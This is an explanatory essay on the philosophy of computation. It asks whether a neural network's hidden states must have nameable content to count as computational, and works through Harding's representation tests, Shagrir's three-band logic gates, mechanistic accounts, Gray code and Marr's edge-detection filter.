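# Must the internal states of a learning system have a readable meaning to count as computational states?

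## What the question asks

A computational state is a state of a system identified by its place in a computation the system carries out. The position of a carry lever in a mechanical adding machine is one, and the charge in a laptop's memory cell is another. Engineers designed both, so someone can also say what each means. One position of the lever, for example, means that there is a one to carry. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind current language and image models, have internal states that no engineer designed. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, little by little, until the outputs come out right, and this produces internal states that clearly do something but that no one can describe. The question is whether such states count as computational. Philosophers of mind have argued for half a century over whether a computational state needs any meaning at all,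 and neural networks give them specific, measurable states to argue about.

### One unit in a trained network

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds one number, its activation. The first layer holds the input and the last holds the output; the units in between are called hidden units. In the simplest networks, each unit after the first layer multiplies the activations in the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network by hand from such units, and one of them has weights of 1 and −1 on its first two inputs. If those inputs are 0.7 and 0.2, its activation is 0.5. If they are swapped, the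 sum is negative, so its activation is 0. A trained network does the same arithmetic, but its weights are set by the training procedure.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses the example of BERT, a language model from 2018, after extra training to classify English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a hypothetical case, one hidden unit in that network has high activation on some sentences and low activation on others. A researcher collects the sentences with the highest activation and finds a question, two lines from a recipe and a remark about the weather, which seem unrelated. She then ablates the unit by holding its activation at zero for every input, and the network misclassifies several hundred sentences that it used to get right. The unit therefore affects the output, but nobody can say what it is for.

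This unit is imaginary, but the same problem is common in real networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally not single units, and that researchers have to posit and discover them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

A state is not computational merely because the output depends on it, since the classifications also depend on the machine's power supply. Being able to match the state to a step in a computation is not enough either. *Computation in Physical Systems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun and passes through four successive temperatures. If they are labeled 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock seems to run through the same sequence as a NOT gate (a circuit that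 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) whose output feeds back into its input. Most accounts of computation do not count this as computing. The first temperature doesn't cause the second, because the sun warms the rock, and a rock at the first temperature in the evening might well cool down instead. The hidden unit's activation is a better candidate for a computational state than the rock's temperature. The layer before the unit determines its activation, which affects the layers after it, and both would hold for sentences the network has never processed. The remaining dispute is whether a state with that kind of causal role must also stand for something.

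### Vehicles, contents and representations

A state's content is what it stands for or is about. Its vehicle is the physical or mathematical item that carries the content. Piccinini (2015), in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, defines a vehicle without mentioning content, as a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change there and leave again. A voltage is a vehicle in this sense whether or not it means anything. Harding points out that only the vehicle interacts with the rest of the system. In a neural network, she takes the natural vehicle to be a pattern of activations across all the inputs in a task, rather than the activation of one unit on one occasion.

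The word "representation" causes more trouble because it has a weak sense and a strong one. In machine learning, Harding notes, people often use it for any intermediate activation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of the term across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describes the same broad usage: any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. The imaginary unit is a representation in this sense, since its activation varies with the input. Philosophers of cognitive science usually mean a state that has a content and that the system uses because of that content. The dispute about computation needs this stronger sense, because in the weak sense every hidden unit that ever changes is a representation and the dispute would already be settled.

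### Three readings of "interpretable"

Someone who asks whether a state is semantically interpretable may be asking whether it has content, whether that content is nameable (meaning that a person could state it in everyday or technical words), or whether anyone has actually read it. People switch between these questions without noticing, and answering one often doesn't answer another.

A greenhouse controller might contain a voltage that follows the air temperature and opens the vents when the air gets hot. That voltage stands for the air temperature, which anyone could put into words, even if no one has ever examined the voltage. Another voltage in the same controller might have developed through automatic tuning, as the controller adjusted itself over many seasons until fewer plants died. It rises under an odd assortment of combinations of temperature, humidity, light and time of day, and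 other parts of the controller use it, along with much else, to set the vents. If this voltage stands for the greenhouse being in one of those conditions, it has a content that nobody can name, because no term in gardening or physics covers them all and a full description would be a list thousands of lines long.

The list could itself count as a name, though a clumsy one. If so, nameability comes in degrees, and the question is how short a description can be while still letting someone predict the voltage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly tie understanding to compression. In their view, an explanation that gives understanding is shorter than the observations it covers and lets a person predict new ones.

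The dependence does run in the other direction, because nobody can correctly describe a content that a state doesn't have. It is easy, though, to attach the wrong words to a state. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of an experimenter looking for the brain response that represents the ripeness of apples. If all the apples come from a variety that reddens as it ripens, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. Only a variety that can be ripe while still green would expose the mistake, and an experimenter who never tries one has labeled the response without reading its meaning.

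It is an open empirical question whether the important states in trained networks mostly have nameable contents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful answer the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that allow networks to handle new cases. They present the principle as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks causally from their internal workings, can succeed only if the principle is true.

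### Harding's three tests

Harding turns three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into a test an experimenter could use to tell whether a state has content. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. An old-fashioned thermostat shows what each condition adds. It contains a strip made of two metals that bends as it warms, and at a certain bend the strip breaks a contact and switches off the furnace.

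The strip carries information about the room because its bend varies with the temperature. Pohl and colleagues use the standard measure of this, mutual information: I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature s and H(s | r) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the internal state r. If the room is warm half the time and cold half the time, the uncertainty is one bit. A strip that always bends in the warm and never in the cold removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit. If the strip has rusted in place, the mutual information is zero. With a neural network, researchers usually train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from the network's activations. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the feature.

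A state can carry information that the system doesn't use, though. The thermostat's plastic cover also swells slightly in the warm, so it carries some information about the temperature, but the furnace doesn't depend on it. If we glued the cover in place, the furnace would work as before, whereas if we glued the strip, the furnace would stop following the room's temperature. The second condition captures this difference. Harding's version of the experiment removes only the information about one property from the activations and checks whether performance on the task drops. Holding a unit at zero is less selective. In the imagined BERT experiment, zeroing the unit removed everything it carried, so the researcher learned that the unit matters but not which information it matters for.

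The third condition is that the state can misrepresent. A lamp next to the thermostat might make the strip bend as it would at 24 degrees when the room is at 15, so the furnace stays off. The strip is then wrong about the room, and this error explains why the people in it are cold. Harding wants the same kind of explanation for networks. If BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, someone might propose that the network has treated "waltzes" as a verb. That proposal makes sense only if some internal state can misrepresent a noun as a verb. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paraphrase, the experimenter checks this by inserting the information for one property into the activations for an input that lacks it, and seeing whether the network makes the predicted mistake.

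The first condition doesn't cover error, because an indicator can be wrong without carrying less information. If the strip is mounted backwards, so that it switches the furnace on in the warm and off in the cold, the mutual information is still exactly one bit. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. This person reaches left for things on the right, yet their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's.

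Calling a state wrong requires a standard for what it represents. With the lamp on, the thermostat's strip gives the wrong temperature for the room but the right one for the air beside the lamp, so we need a reason to say that it represents the temperature of the room rather than of that air. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, discuss an answer with a long history in philosophy: a part represents what it is supposed to indicate, and it is supposed to indicate whatever allowed the system to function properly when selection favoured that part. On this account, smoke indicates fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke wasn't selected to indicate fire. For a network, Harding takes the standard from the task, with learning replacing selection. She admits that this gets complicated when a model such as BERT trains first on one objective and then on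 another.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, the possibility of error. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so the possibility of error does not belong in a list meant to diagnose representation. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because that makes claims about representation less general. Part of the difficulty is that "information", as the philosopher Fred Dretske uses the word, is never false. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, a state can carry the information that the room is warm only if the room is warm, so error has to come from somewhere else. Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

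The three conditions also have a limit that matters for the imaginary unit. All three start from a property the researcher already has in mind; formally, Harding assumes a finite set of labels and a correct answer for every input. The researcher can try "has a plural subject" or "is a question" and find that each one fails, but this rules out only the labels she tried and can't show that the unit stands for nothing. She could cheat by inventing the label "sentence on which this unit runs high". The unit carries perfect information about that, and ablating it does harm, so the first two conditions look easy to meet. But the label fails the third, because the unit could never misrepresent its own activation. Anyone who drops the third condition needs another way to exclude such labels.

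### The main positions

Philosophers disagree about what makes a process the computation it is. In *Explaining computation without semantics*, Fresco (2010) sorts their views by whether they appeal to semantic, causal or functional properties.

On the semantic view, which computation a system performs depends partly on what its states represent, and a state that represents nothing is not a computational state. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this view its slogan, "no computation without representation", in 1981. On the mechanistic view, which Piccinini defends, a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule that depends only on differences between parts of the vehicles. Many of these vehicles represent things, but they don't have to.

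Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, argues that in many neural networks the computation happens at a finer grain than the representation. The network computes with single units and connections, none of which has content of its own. Content belongs to distributed representations, which are patterns of activity over many units. On this account, the imaginary unit could be part of a computation even if it had no content, and the system it belongs to could still have meaningful representations.

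The semantic view is the most demanding of these. It requires a computational state to have content, but not content that a human can name or that anyone has read. Frances Egan, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the semantic accounts, holds that the contents that matter for computation are mathematical ones, such as numbers and functions, so a state can qualify without standing for anything in the everyday world. Some philosophers, Egan among them, think that ascribing content is only a useful device for prediction and explanation, and that content is not a real property of the state. For them, a content that no one could ever ascribe is hard to make sense of, but even they can allow for contents that nobody has ascribed yet. So the researcher's failure to find anything in common between a question, two lines of a recipe and a remark about the weather does not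 alone give a defender of Fodor's slogan a reason to deny that the unit's activation is a computational state.

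## One circuit that is both an AND gate and an OR gate

The imaginary unit in BERT is a hard test for theories of computation because nobody knows what it is for. A logic gate, one of the basic switching circuits of a digital computer, is much simpler. Engineers design it, and a table of a few lines describes everything it does. Philosophers still disagree about which computation it performs, and about whether its states need content for that question to have an answer.

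### Two voltages

Suppose a gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts when both inputs are, and at 0 volts otherwise. Engineers treat such voltages as the binary digits 0 and 1. The operation AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, while OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1. The gate computes AND if 5 volts counts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, but it computes OR if the assignment is reversed.

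| Inputs | Output | 5 V read as 1 (AND) | 5 V read as 0 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

By convention, the low voltage usually represents 0, but nothing in the gate makes that correct. The philosopher Mark Sprevak used this example in 2010. *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst 2016) recounts his conclusion that we can't say which computation the gate performs until we know which digit 5 volts represents.

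One could reply that the two readings differ only in their labels, since swapping the 0s and 1s throughout the table for AND gives the table for OR. Perhaps the gate does one thing, and we have two ways of writing it down.

### Three voltages

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, uses a gate for which that reply doesn't work. Its voltages fall into three bands: low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and every other combination gives a middle output. Low stands for 0 and high for 1 throughout, so the only choice is whether middle stands for 0 or 1. The gate computes AND if middle stands for 0, and OR if it stands for 1. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six lines cover every case.

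| Inputs | Output | Middle grouped with low (AND) | Middle grouped with high (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

This circuit matches a computation more closely than the rock warming in the sun does. Its inputs cause its output, each grouping of voltages holds for every input the gate can receive, and each grouping puts neighbouring voltages together, as ordinary chips do. Shagrir's claim is also far weaker than the claim that every physical system implements every computation.

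The ambiguity carries over to larger circuits. Shagrir describes another three-band gate, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If the middle band counts as 0, this gate computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. If the middle band counts as 1, it computes OR. When the AND/OR gate and the XOR/OR gate receive the same two high inputs, the first gives a high output and the second a middle one. If middle is 0, the outputs side by side read 10, which is binary for 2, so the circuit has added 1 and 1. If middle is 1, they read 11, and the circuit has performed OR twice. Shagrir cites a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that with five or more such gates the two readings are almost never equivalent.

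Both groupings can give the same operation but assign different values to the same state. Consider a gate whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. It computes AND whether middle counts as 0 or as 1, but two middle inputs are a pair of 0s under the first grouping and a pair of 1s under the second.

### From the gate to the semantic view

Shagrir builds an argument for the semantic view on these gates. In outline, it runs:

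1. One physical system can implement several different arrangements of logic gates at the same time.
2. When we say which computation the system performs, we may count only one of these, and which one we count can change with the task.
3. So something beyond the implementation must settle which one counts.
4. What settles it is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

The tables show that one system can implement two arrangements. "Implement" means only that the voltages follow the table under a fixed grouping, and Shagrir doesn't think this requires any content.

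The claim that only one of the arrangements counts is more contentious. The evidence for it is how people compare machines. Suppose one shop adds up its bills on a circuit of three-band gates and another uses ordinary two-band gates. We would naturally say that the two circuits perform the same computation, although only the three-band circuit could also be read as a pair of OR gates. If the first shop then moves its circuit to a job that relies on the OR reading, the two circuits no longer perform the same computation, though neither has changed physically. This seems to describe correctly how we talk about computers, but it is less clear whether we can infer anything about the machines from it.

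If only one grouping counts, the voltages can't determine which, because they are the same under both. Temperature doesn't have this problem. A piece of wood and a piece of metal can both be at 20 degrees, and nothing further has to select that temperature, since each has only one.

The remaining option is content. Suppose the AND/OR gate is part of a sensor that sorts fruit. Shagrir says it computes AND if low and middle outputs stand for apples and high ones for oranges, and OR if low outputs stand for apples and both middle and high ones for oranges. The computation depends only on which states share a content, so it stays the same if we replace apples and oranges with green and red and keep the grouping. That is a surprisingly small role for meaning in a theory that makes it essential to computation. It also seems to mean that Shagrir can't use the two-voltage gate as evidence. Swapping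 the digits there changes what each voltage stands for, but the two voltages have different contents on both readings, so the grouping doesn't change. Sprevak's version of the argument works only if the digits themselves matter.

The argument also starts from systems whose states already have content, and Shagrir grants that he doesn't deal directly with systems whose states have none. So content might determine the computation in systems that have it, while something else determines it in systems without it. Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) attributes a similar view to Lee, a pluralist about computation. To rule it out, defenders of the semantic view need a separate argument that everything that computes has content, because the gate example doesn't show this.

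### Computation below the level of logic

Dewhurst accepts that nobody can tell whether a gate is an AND gate or an OR gate without assigning content to its voltages, but he denies that whether it is AND or OR is a question about computation. The two-voltage gate's physical mirror image gives 5 volts if at least one input is at 5 volts. An engineer with a voltmeter could tell the two devices apart without knowing what the voltages mean. For Dewhurst, that physical difference is enough to say which computation each performs. In his view, the three-band gate's computation is likewise just its pattern of voltages, and people add the descriptions AND and OR afterwards.

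This makes it very hard for two machines to perform the same computation. Dewhurst admits that a three-band adder and a two-band adder count as computationally different, and that perhaps no two physical systems are ever computationally equivalent. Two chips from the same factory, for example, might switch at 2.4 and 2.5 volts. He is unsure how best to respond, but considers letting experts decide which physical differences matter, as they do when comparing two cardiovascular systems. Shagrir replies that if experts may ignore the middle band when they explain how a circuit adds, they are counting one of the implemented functions and disregarding the other, which is the step in the argument that Dewhurst wanted to block.

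Dimitri Coelho Mollo's version avoids the worst of this. As Shagrir explains it, Coelho Mollo takes a computation to be a functional profile. We label the classes of states that a device treats alike A, B and C, and write its table in those letters. Chips that switch at 2.4 and 2.5 volts then have the same profile, and so does a suitable device that runs on water pressure. Coelho Mollo uses teleological function to decide which differences belong in the profile. A thing's teleological function is what it is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. He adds in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation* that because a system can fail to do what it is for, this also explains how a machine can compute the wrong thing.

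Two-band and three-band gates still never perform the same computation on this view. Coelho Mollo accepts this, because a three-band gate can do more. Shagrir objects that this conclusion conflicts with how scientists explain things. To explain how a circuit adds, we say that it combines AND with XOR, and we leave out the spare band. If computation lies below the level of logic, this isn't a computational explanation. Coelho Mollo could keep the explanation and call it something else, so the dispute is partly about terminology. But much of what neuroscientists call computational explanation has this form, so a theory of computation that excludes it covers much less than people wanted.

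Coelho Mollo raises a difficulty specific to teleological function in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*. Computation is supposed to be independent of what its vehicles are made of, but teleological functions are sensitive to physical makeup, so there may be no such thing as a function to compute. According to Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, Coelho Mollo's solution is to separate the abstract classification of a computation from the physical mechanism that carries it out. Fuentes thinks this separation is unnecessary. Software can help an engineer design a bridge or serve a very different goal, but it always helps by performing digital operations, so performing them can be its function.

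### The gate's surroundings

Piccinini concedes more. He agrees that the three-band gate implements both functions and that something outside it helps to decide which one counts, but he denies that this outside factor has to be content. He prefers a classification by function within the mechanism and its immediate surroundings. In a draft of *Computation Without Representation*, Piccinini (2004) defends this classification as the one that computability theorists and computer designers use.

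The gate's surroundings could decide whether it counts as AND or OR. If its output is connected to a mechanical arm that moves only when the output is high, then low and middle outputs have the same effect. The relevant function is therefore AND, and we can determine this without asking what the voltages stand for.

Shagrir then changes the example so that a middle output moves the arm a little. The gate computes AND if what matters is whether the arm makes a large movement, and OR if what matters is whether it moves at all. We still have to decide how to classify the middle case, which is now a movement instead of an output band. Looking at the movement's effects on the environment may not help. Perhaps only a large movement reaches the apples on a tree, which favours AND, but a smaller movement might reach small apples.

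Piccinini could answer that an arm with three kinds of movement calls for a function with three values, which is neither AND nor OR. Shagrir anticipates this in his 2018 article. He replies that the example only has to show that nearby effects don't remove every ambiguity, and that one can always add more sizes of movement. But the same ambiguity can arise for content, which weakens his reply. Suppose low outputs stand for lemons, middle ones for oranges and high ones for apples. We could sort these contents into citrus fruit and apples, which gives AND, or into lemons and everything else, which gives OR. Content settled the question in the fruit sensor because that example had exactly two contents, and an arm with exactly two movements would settle it equally well.

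In another of Shagrir's cases, the content of the outputs and their effect on the arm support different classifications. Middle and high outputs stand for oranges and low ones for apples, but only a high output moves the arm. We need to treat the device as an OR gate to explain how it sorts fruit, but as an AND gate to explain when the arm moves. Shagrir argues that we should classify it by the sorting, because scientists do offer computational explanations of tasks that they describe in terms of content, such as detecting edges in an image. Piccinini agrees that they do. This gives content a role whenever the task itself involves content, but it doesn't show that content would determine the classification if we only wanted to know why the arm moved.

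Shagrir allows that a broader kind of function, one that extends into the environment, might resolve every case, but says that nobody has shown that it does. Suppose a small bird has a three-band gate in its brain, where a high output makes it fly off and a middle output makes it crouch. If crouching saved its ancestors from hawks about as well as flying did, we have a reason to group middle with high, because both helped the birds survive. But that reason is very close to a theory of content, which is a problem for Piccinini. On the selection-based account that explains how the thermostat's strip can misrepresent, a state that birds have because it helped them escape hawks may well represent hawks. Shagrir makes the more general point that if function and content always select the same computation, function may simply explain what content is, and the semantic view can accept that.

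### Locks and sprinklers

A theory of computation also needs a criterion for which things compute. Piccinini requires the vehicles of computation to be medium-independent, meaning that the rule does not depend on most of their physical properties. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that this condition is either too broad or too narrow.

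Maley's main example of how too many things could count as computing is an ordinary cylinder lock. Its input is the pattern of heights along a key, its internal state is the position of its pins, and its output is open or shut. The key can be brass or steel, hot or cold, since only the heights matter. The lock's function is to process those heights, so it seems to meet every condition for computing. A rotating lawn sprinkler, which turns water pressure and the position of its nozzle into a jet of water, seems to meet them too. One could exclude such things by requiring that the rule be medium-independent by definition, like the abstract rule that a computer designer starts from. But neurons have no such definition, so this requirement would also exclude brains.

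Fuentes replies that Piccinini's 2020 version of the theory is stricter, because it requires both the mechanism and the things it works on to be realizable in physically different ways. A mousetrap can use a spring or a falling cage, but it has to work on mice, so it isn't a computer. A cylinder lock also fails if it is described as a device that responds to shapes. But if it is described more broadly, as a device that opens only for the right pattern, it does the same job as a magnetic card reader, and Fuentes accepts that it computes. The sprinkler doesn't compute, because how well it works hardly depends on its exact turning speed.

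Nobody objects to saying that a program that checks passwords computes, so it isn't so strange to say the same of a lock. A more serious worry is that whether the lock computes now depends on how broadly we describe its purpose, when the theory was supposed to give an answer that doesn't depend on the observer.

The semantic view also has trouble deciding which systems count as computing. Coelho Mollo points out that computer scientists count many systems as computing even though their states don't seem to stand for anything in the outside world. He adds that the semantic view needs a theory of representation, and that this theory can't appeal to computation without being circular. Shagrir replies that a theory of the mind can still explain content in terms of computation if it also explains the content of the computational states in non-mental terms. This avoids the circularity, but the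 semantic view still needs that non-mental explanation.

### Fodor's mixed position

Fodor gave the semantic view its slogan, but he did not think that content determines which computation a system performs. In a 1980 passage that Shagrir quotes, he calls computational processes "both symbolic and formal". They are symbolic because they are defined over representations, and formal because they operate on those representations through their syntax, roughly their shape. A pocket calculator responds to the physical form of its digits, so it would run the same way whatever they stood for, if anything.

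Fodor therefore uses representation and form for different purposes, as Shagrir's 2018 article notes. He uses representation to separate things that compute, such as brains, from things that don't, such as stomachs, and form to separate one kind of computation from another. On this view, a gate computes only if its voltages stand for something, but which computation it performs depends only on their form.

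The three-band gate is a problem for this because it is unclear which of its voltages have the same form. Similarly, a capital A and a small a count as the same letter when checking spelling but as different characters when checking a password. Shagrir agrees with Fodor that the gate responds only to voltages, and that their meaning doesn't affect how it runs. But their meaning may still help determine how we classify the process, which is a separate question. Fodor could insist that the three bands are three forms, but then, like Coelho Mollo, he would face the objection that his view implies a three-band adder and a two-band adder never perform the same computation.

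### What kind of content would be enough

Even if Shagrir is right that content fixes the computation, the content need not be anything a person could name. Suppose we put the AND/OR gate into the greenhouse controller whose automatic tuning produced a voltage for an odd assortment of conditions. If middle and high outputs both mean that the greenhouse is in at least one of those conditions, and low outputs mean that it is in none, the gate computes OR. This grouping depends only on middle and high having the same content, however long that content would take to describe, so the gate would compute OR even if nobody ever examined it.

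Hidden units lie between a network's inputs and outputs. According to Shagrir, the content of the inputs and outputs is often enough to fix the computation, but sometimes it fits equally well with two ways of grouping the system's activations into states. One grouping might treat a range of internal activations as a single state, while another divides it into two. The choice between them then depends on whether that range carries one content or two. If the internal states have no content at all, Shagrir wrote in 2018, the system's computational identity is "truly" indeterminate. So even on the semantic view, a network could perform a definite computation although some of its hidden units represent nothing, as long as the content of its other states fits only one grouping.

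## Brightness signals, edges and shading

Philosophers dispute whether a logic gate's voltages represent anything, but the output of a light sensor plainly represents the amount of light at one spot. It is harder to say what the signal represents once later parts of the system have processed it.

"Grey-coded" brightness can mean brightness stored as grey levels, which are numbers that run from dark to light, or such numbers written in Gray code, a binary ordering named after the engineer Frank Gray. Both can lead to internal states that are easy to compute but awkward to put into words.

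### Gray code

Suppose a sensor tells apart eight intensities of light, from 0 (dark) to 7 (bright), and reports each one with three binary digits.

| Intensity | Ordinary binary | Gray code | Middle digit of the Gray code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 | off |
| 1 | 001 | 001 | off |
| 2 | 010 | 011 | on |
| 3 | 011 | 010 | on |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | on |
| 5 | 101 | 111 | on |
| 6 | 110 | 101 | off |
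| 7 | 111 | 100 | off |

Engineers choose Gray code because neighbouring values differ in exactly one digit. In ordinary binary, going from 3 to 4 changes all three digits, from 011 to 100. Circuits rarely switch them all at exactly the same moment, so a device that reads them halfway through the change might get 111 and report an intensity of 7. In Gray code the same step changes only the first digit, from 010 to 110, so a badly timed reading gives either 3 or 4.

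The drawback is that most of the digits become harder to describe. The first digit is on for the brighter half of the scale. The middle one is on from 2 to 5, a property with no exact name, though "middling" is close. The last one is on for 1, 2, 5 and 6. In a version with eight digits and 256 intensities, the last digit would be on for 64 separate pairs of values.

A circuit can still use the code. To decode it, the circuit copies the first digit, then XORs each decoded digit with the next Gray digit. For 111, the first decoded digit is 1, the second is 1 XOR 1 = 0, and the third is 0 XOR 1 = 1. The result is 101, binary for 5. The code 100 decodes to 111, or 7. By comparing the decoded values, the circuit correctly identifies the second point as brighter. If it treated the codes as ordinary binary, it would compare 7 with 4 and get the order wrong.

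The middle digit passes Harding's three tests for having content. If the eight intensities are equally common, the digit removes one of the three bits of uncertainty about the intensity. The decoder uses that information, so if the digit were stuck at 0, the decoder would report an intensity of 3 as 0 and an intensity of 4 as 7. In both cases the stuck digit would misrepresent the light, and that error would explain the wrong report.

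The digit's effect on the result depends on the first digit. In the darker half of the scale, switching the digit on means more light, and in the brighter half it means less. The average intensity is therefore 3.5 whether the digit is on or off, so someone who only checked whether the digit goes along with brighter light would wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with brightness.

The sensor's designer doesn't need a name for the range from 2 to 5 either. The one-digit rule and the decoding procedure explain why the device works. They would explain a twenty-digit version equally well, although no one would ever write out what each digit stands for.

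### Edges in a row of numbers

A row of six points with brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 has an obvious edge in the middle, but a machine needs a procedure to find it. It can subtract each value from the next, which gives 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, and then do the same to the results, which gives the second differences, 0, 40, −40, 0. The edge lies where the second differences change sign.

The single 40 in the first differences already marks the edge, but the second subtraction helps because edges in real pictures are usually gradual. In the row 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, the first differences are 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, and we would have to decide how large a difference counts as an edge. The second differences are 10, 10, −10, −10, which still change sign once, in the middle of the edge, where brightness rises fastest. A steady rise such as 10, 20, 30, 40 has second differences of zero, so the procedure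 finds no edge there.

Second differences are sensitive to noise. A single stray point, as in 10, 10, 12, 10, 10, gives 2, −4, 2, which changes sign twice where there is no edge. In 1980, the vision scientists David Marr and Ellen Hildreth addressed this with a method that first blurs the brightness values, by a larger or smaller amount, and then takes the second derivative along the image's two dimensions (De Sousa 1991, *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*). The second derivative is the continuous counterpart of the second difference.

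The filter computes ∇²(G ∗ I), where I is the image and G is a Gaussian, the bell-shaped set of weights that blurs it. The star is convolution, which replaces each point with a weighted sum of the points around it. ∇² is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives across and down the image. The filter can also be written as (∇²G) ∗ I, so one set of weights can blur and differentiate in a single step. These weights have one sign in the centre and the opposite sign in a ring around it, and they cancel in an evenly lit region. The method then finds zero-crossings, which Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, defines as points where a function's value changes sign. In the filtered image, these points correspond to sharp changes in brightness.

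De Sousa asks whether an eye that works like this must know calculus. A falling stone conforms to the laws of motion without knowing them, whereas a cook may follow a recipe she has memorized. De Sousa draws on a distinction from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who points out that a system can execute a program without containing a statement of it. A set of weights can take second derivatives without containing a formula for them. So we can leave aside whether the eye represents the rule and ask only about the values that the rule produces.

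### What the filtered values stand for

The +40 at the third point of the row is the result of 10 − 2 × 10 + 50. It also indicates that the third point is darker than the average of its two neighbours, which is 30. If the picture shows a dark table in front of a white wall, the +40 and the −40 next to it might together stand for the edge of the table.

Egan thinks that only the mathematics identifies the computation. In Marr's theory, the filter computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, and this description distinguishes it from other mechanisms. Egan calls the description "environment neutral", because the filter would still compute that function in a world where light behaved differently. Egan also uses a model of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the object to find the movement it needs. A sailor who knows the distance and bearing from the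 home port to both the ship and some buried treasure can set a course by the same subtraction. The brain and the sailor perform the same computation, although the positions they subtract are those of different things.

On Egan's view, talk of the table's edge is a gloss, an informal characterization that serves some purpose of ours. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of a 2025 book, describes one such purpose, which is to sort the filter's runs into accurate and mistaken ones. If a scratch on a camera lens produces a zero-crossing, the filter has done its arithmetic correctly, but we call the result a mistake because we want to explain how the system finds objects. Egan attributes the explanation of the system's success to the ecological component of the theory rather than to the gloss. This component consists of general facts about the surroundings,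 such as that sharp changes in brightness usually occur where objects end.

In the comments below the summary, a reader objected that the theorist begins with a capacity such as seeing where things are, which already involves content, so content can't be a later addition. Egan replied that a description of what we want to explain may involve content even if the explanation doesn't. That seems right as a point of logic. An explanation of how a clock tells the time, for example, may mention only springs and gears. The reader also argued that we need some idea of what the system is doing before we can pick out the relevant facts about its surroundings, and Egan partly concedes this. A state in a frog's brain correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things, and which of these a theorist mentions depends on what the theorist is trying to explain.

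Egan also argues in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that a theory should be kept separate from its gloss because theorists want the theory to hold even in settings where a particular gloss would make no sense.

### The same circuit in another sense organ

The example that best shows Egan's point comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who used it to argue for the opposite conclusion. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, imagines a component of the visual system, the "visex", that works out the shape of a surface from small differences between the images in the two eyes. A physically identical component, the "audex", works out certain properties of sounds in the auditory system of some creature, real or imagined. Swapping the two components would make no noticeable difference to the creatures' behaviour or inner workings. Egan concludes that the components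 are computationally identical, even though the states of one concern surfaces and those of the other sounds.

Marr's filter can also be applied to sound. If the numbers 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 are the loudness of a sound at six successive moments, the second differences are still 0, 40, −40, 0, but the change of sign now marks the moment when the sound gets louder. The +40 no longer has anything to do with tables, whatever it meant in the eye.

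The swap shows that the same circuit can carry different contents, but an opponent could accept every physical detail of it and still deny that "computation" is the name for what stays the same. Egan argues that it is by appealing to scientific practice. On her account, a computational theory groups physical states into symbols using a mapping that doesn't refer to meaning, and two physically identical systems allow exactly the same mappings. When a theorist calls a state an edge signal, the phrase only identifies the state until someone can describe it formally.

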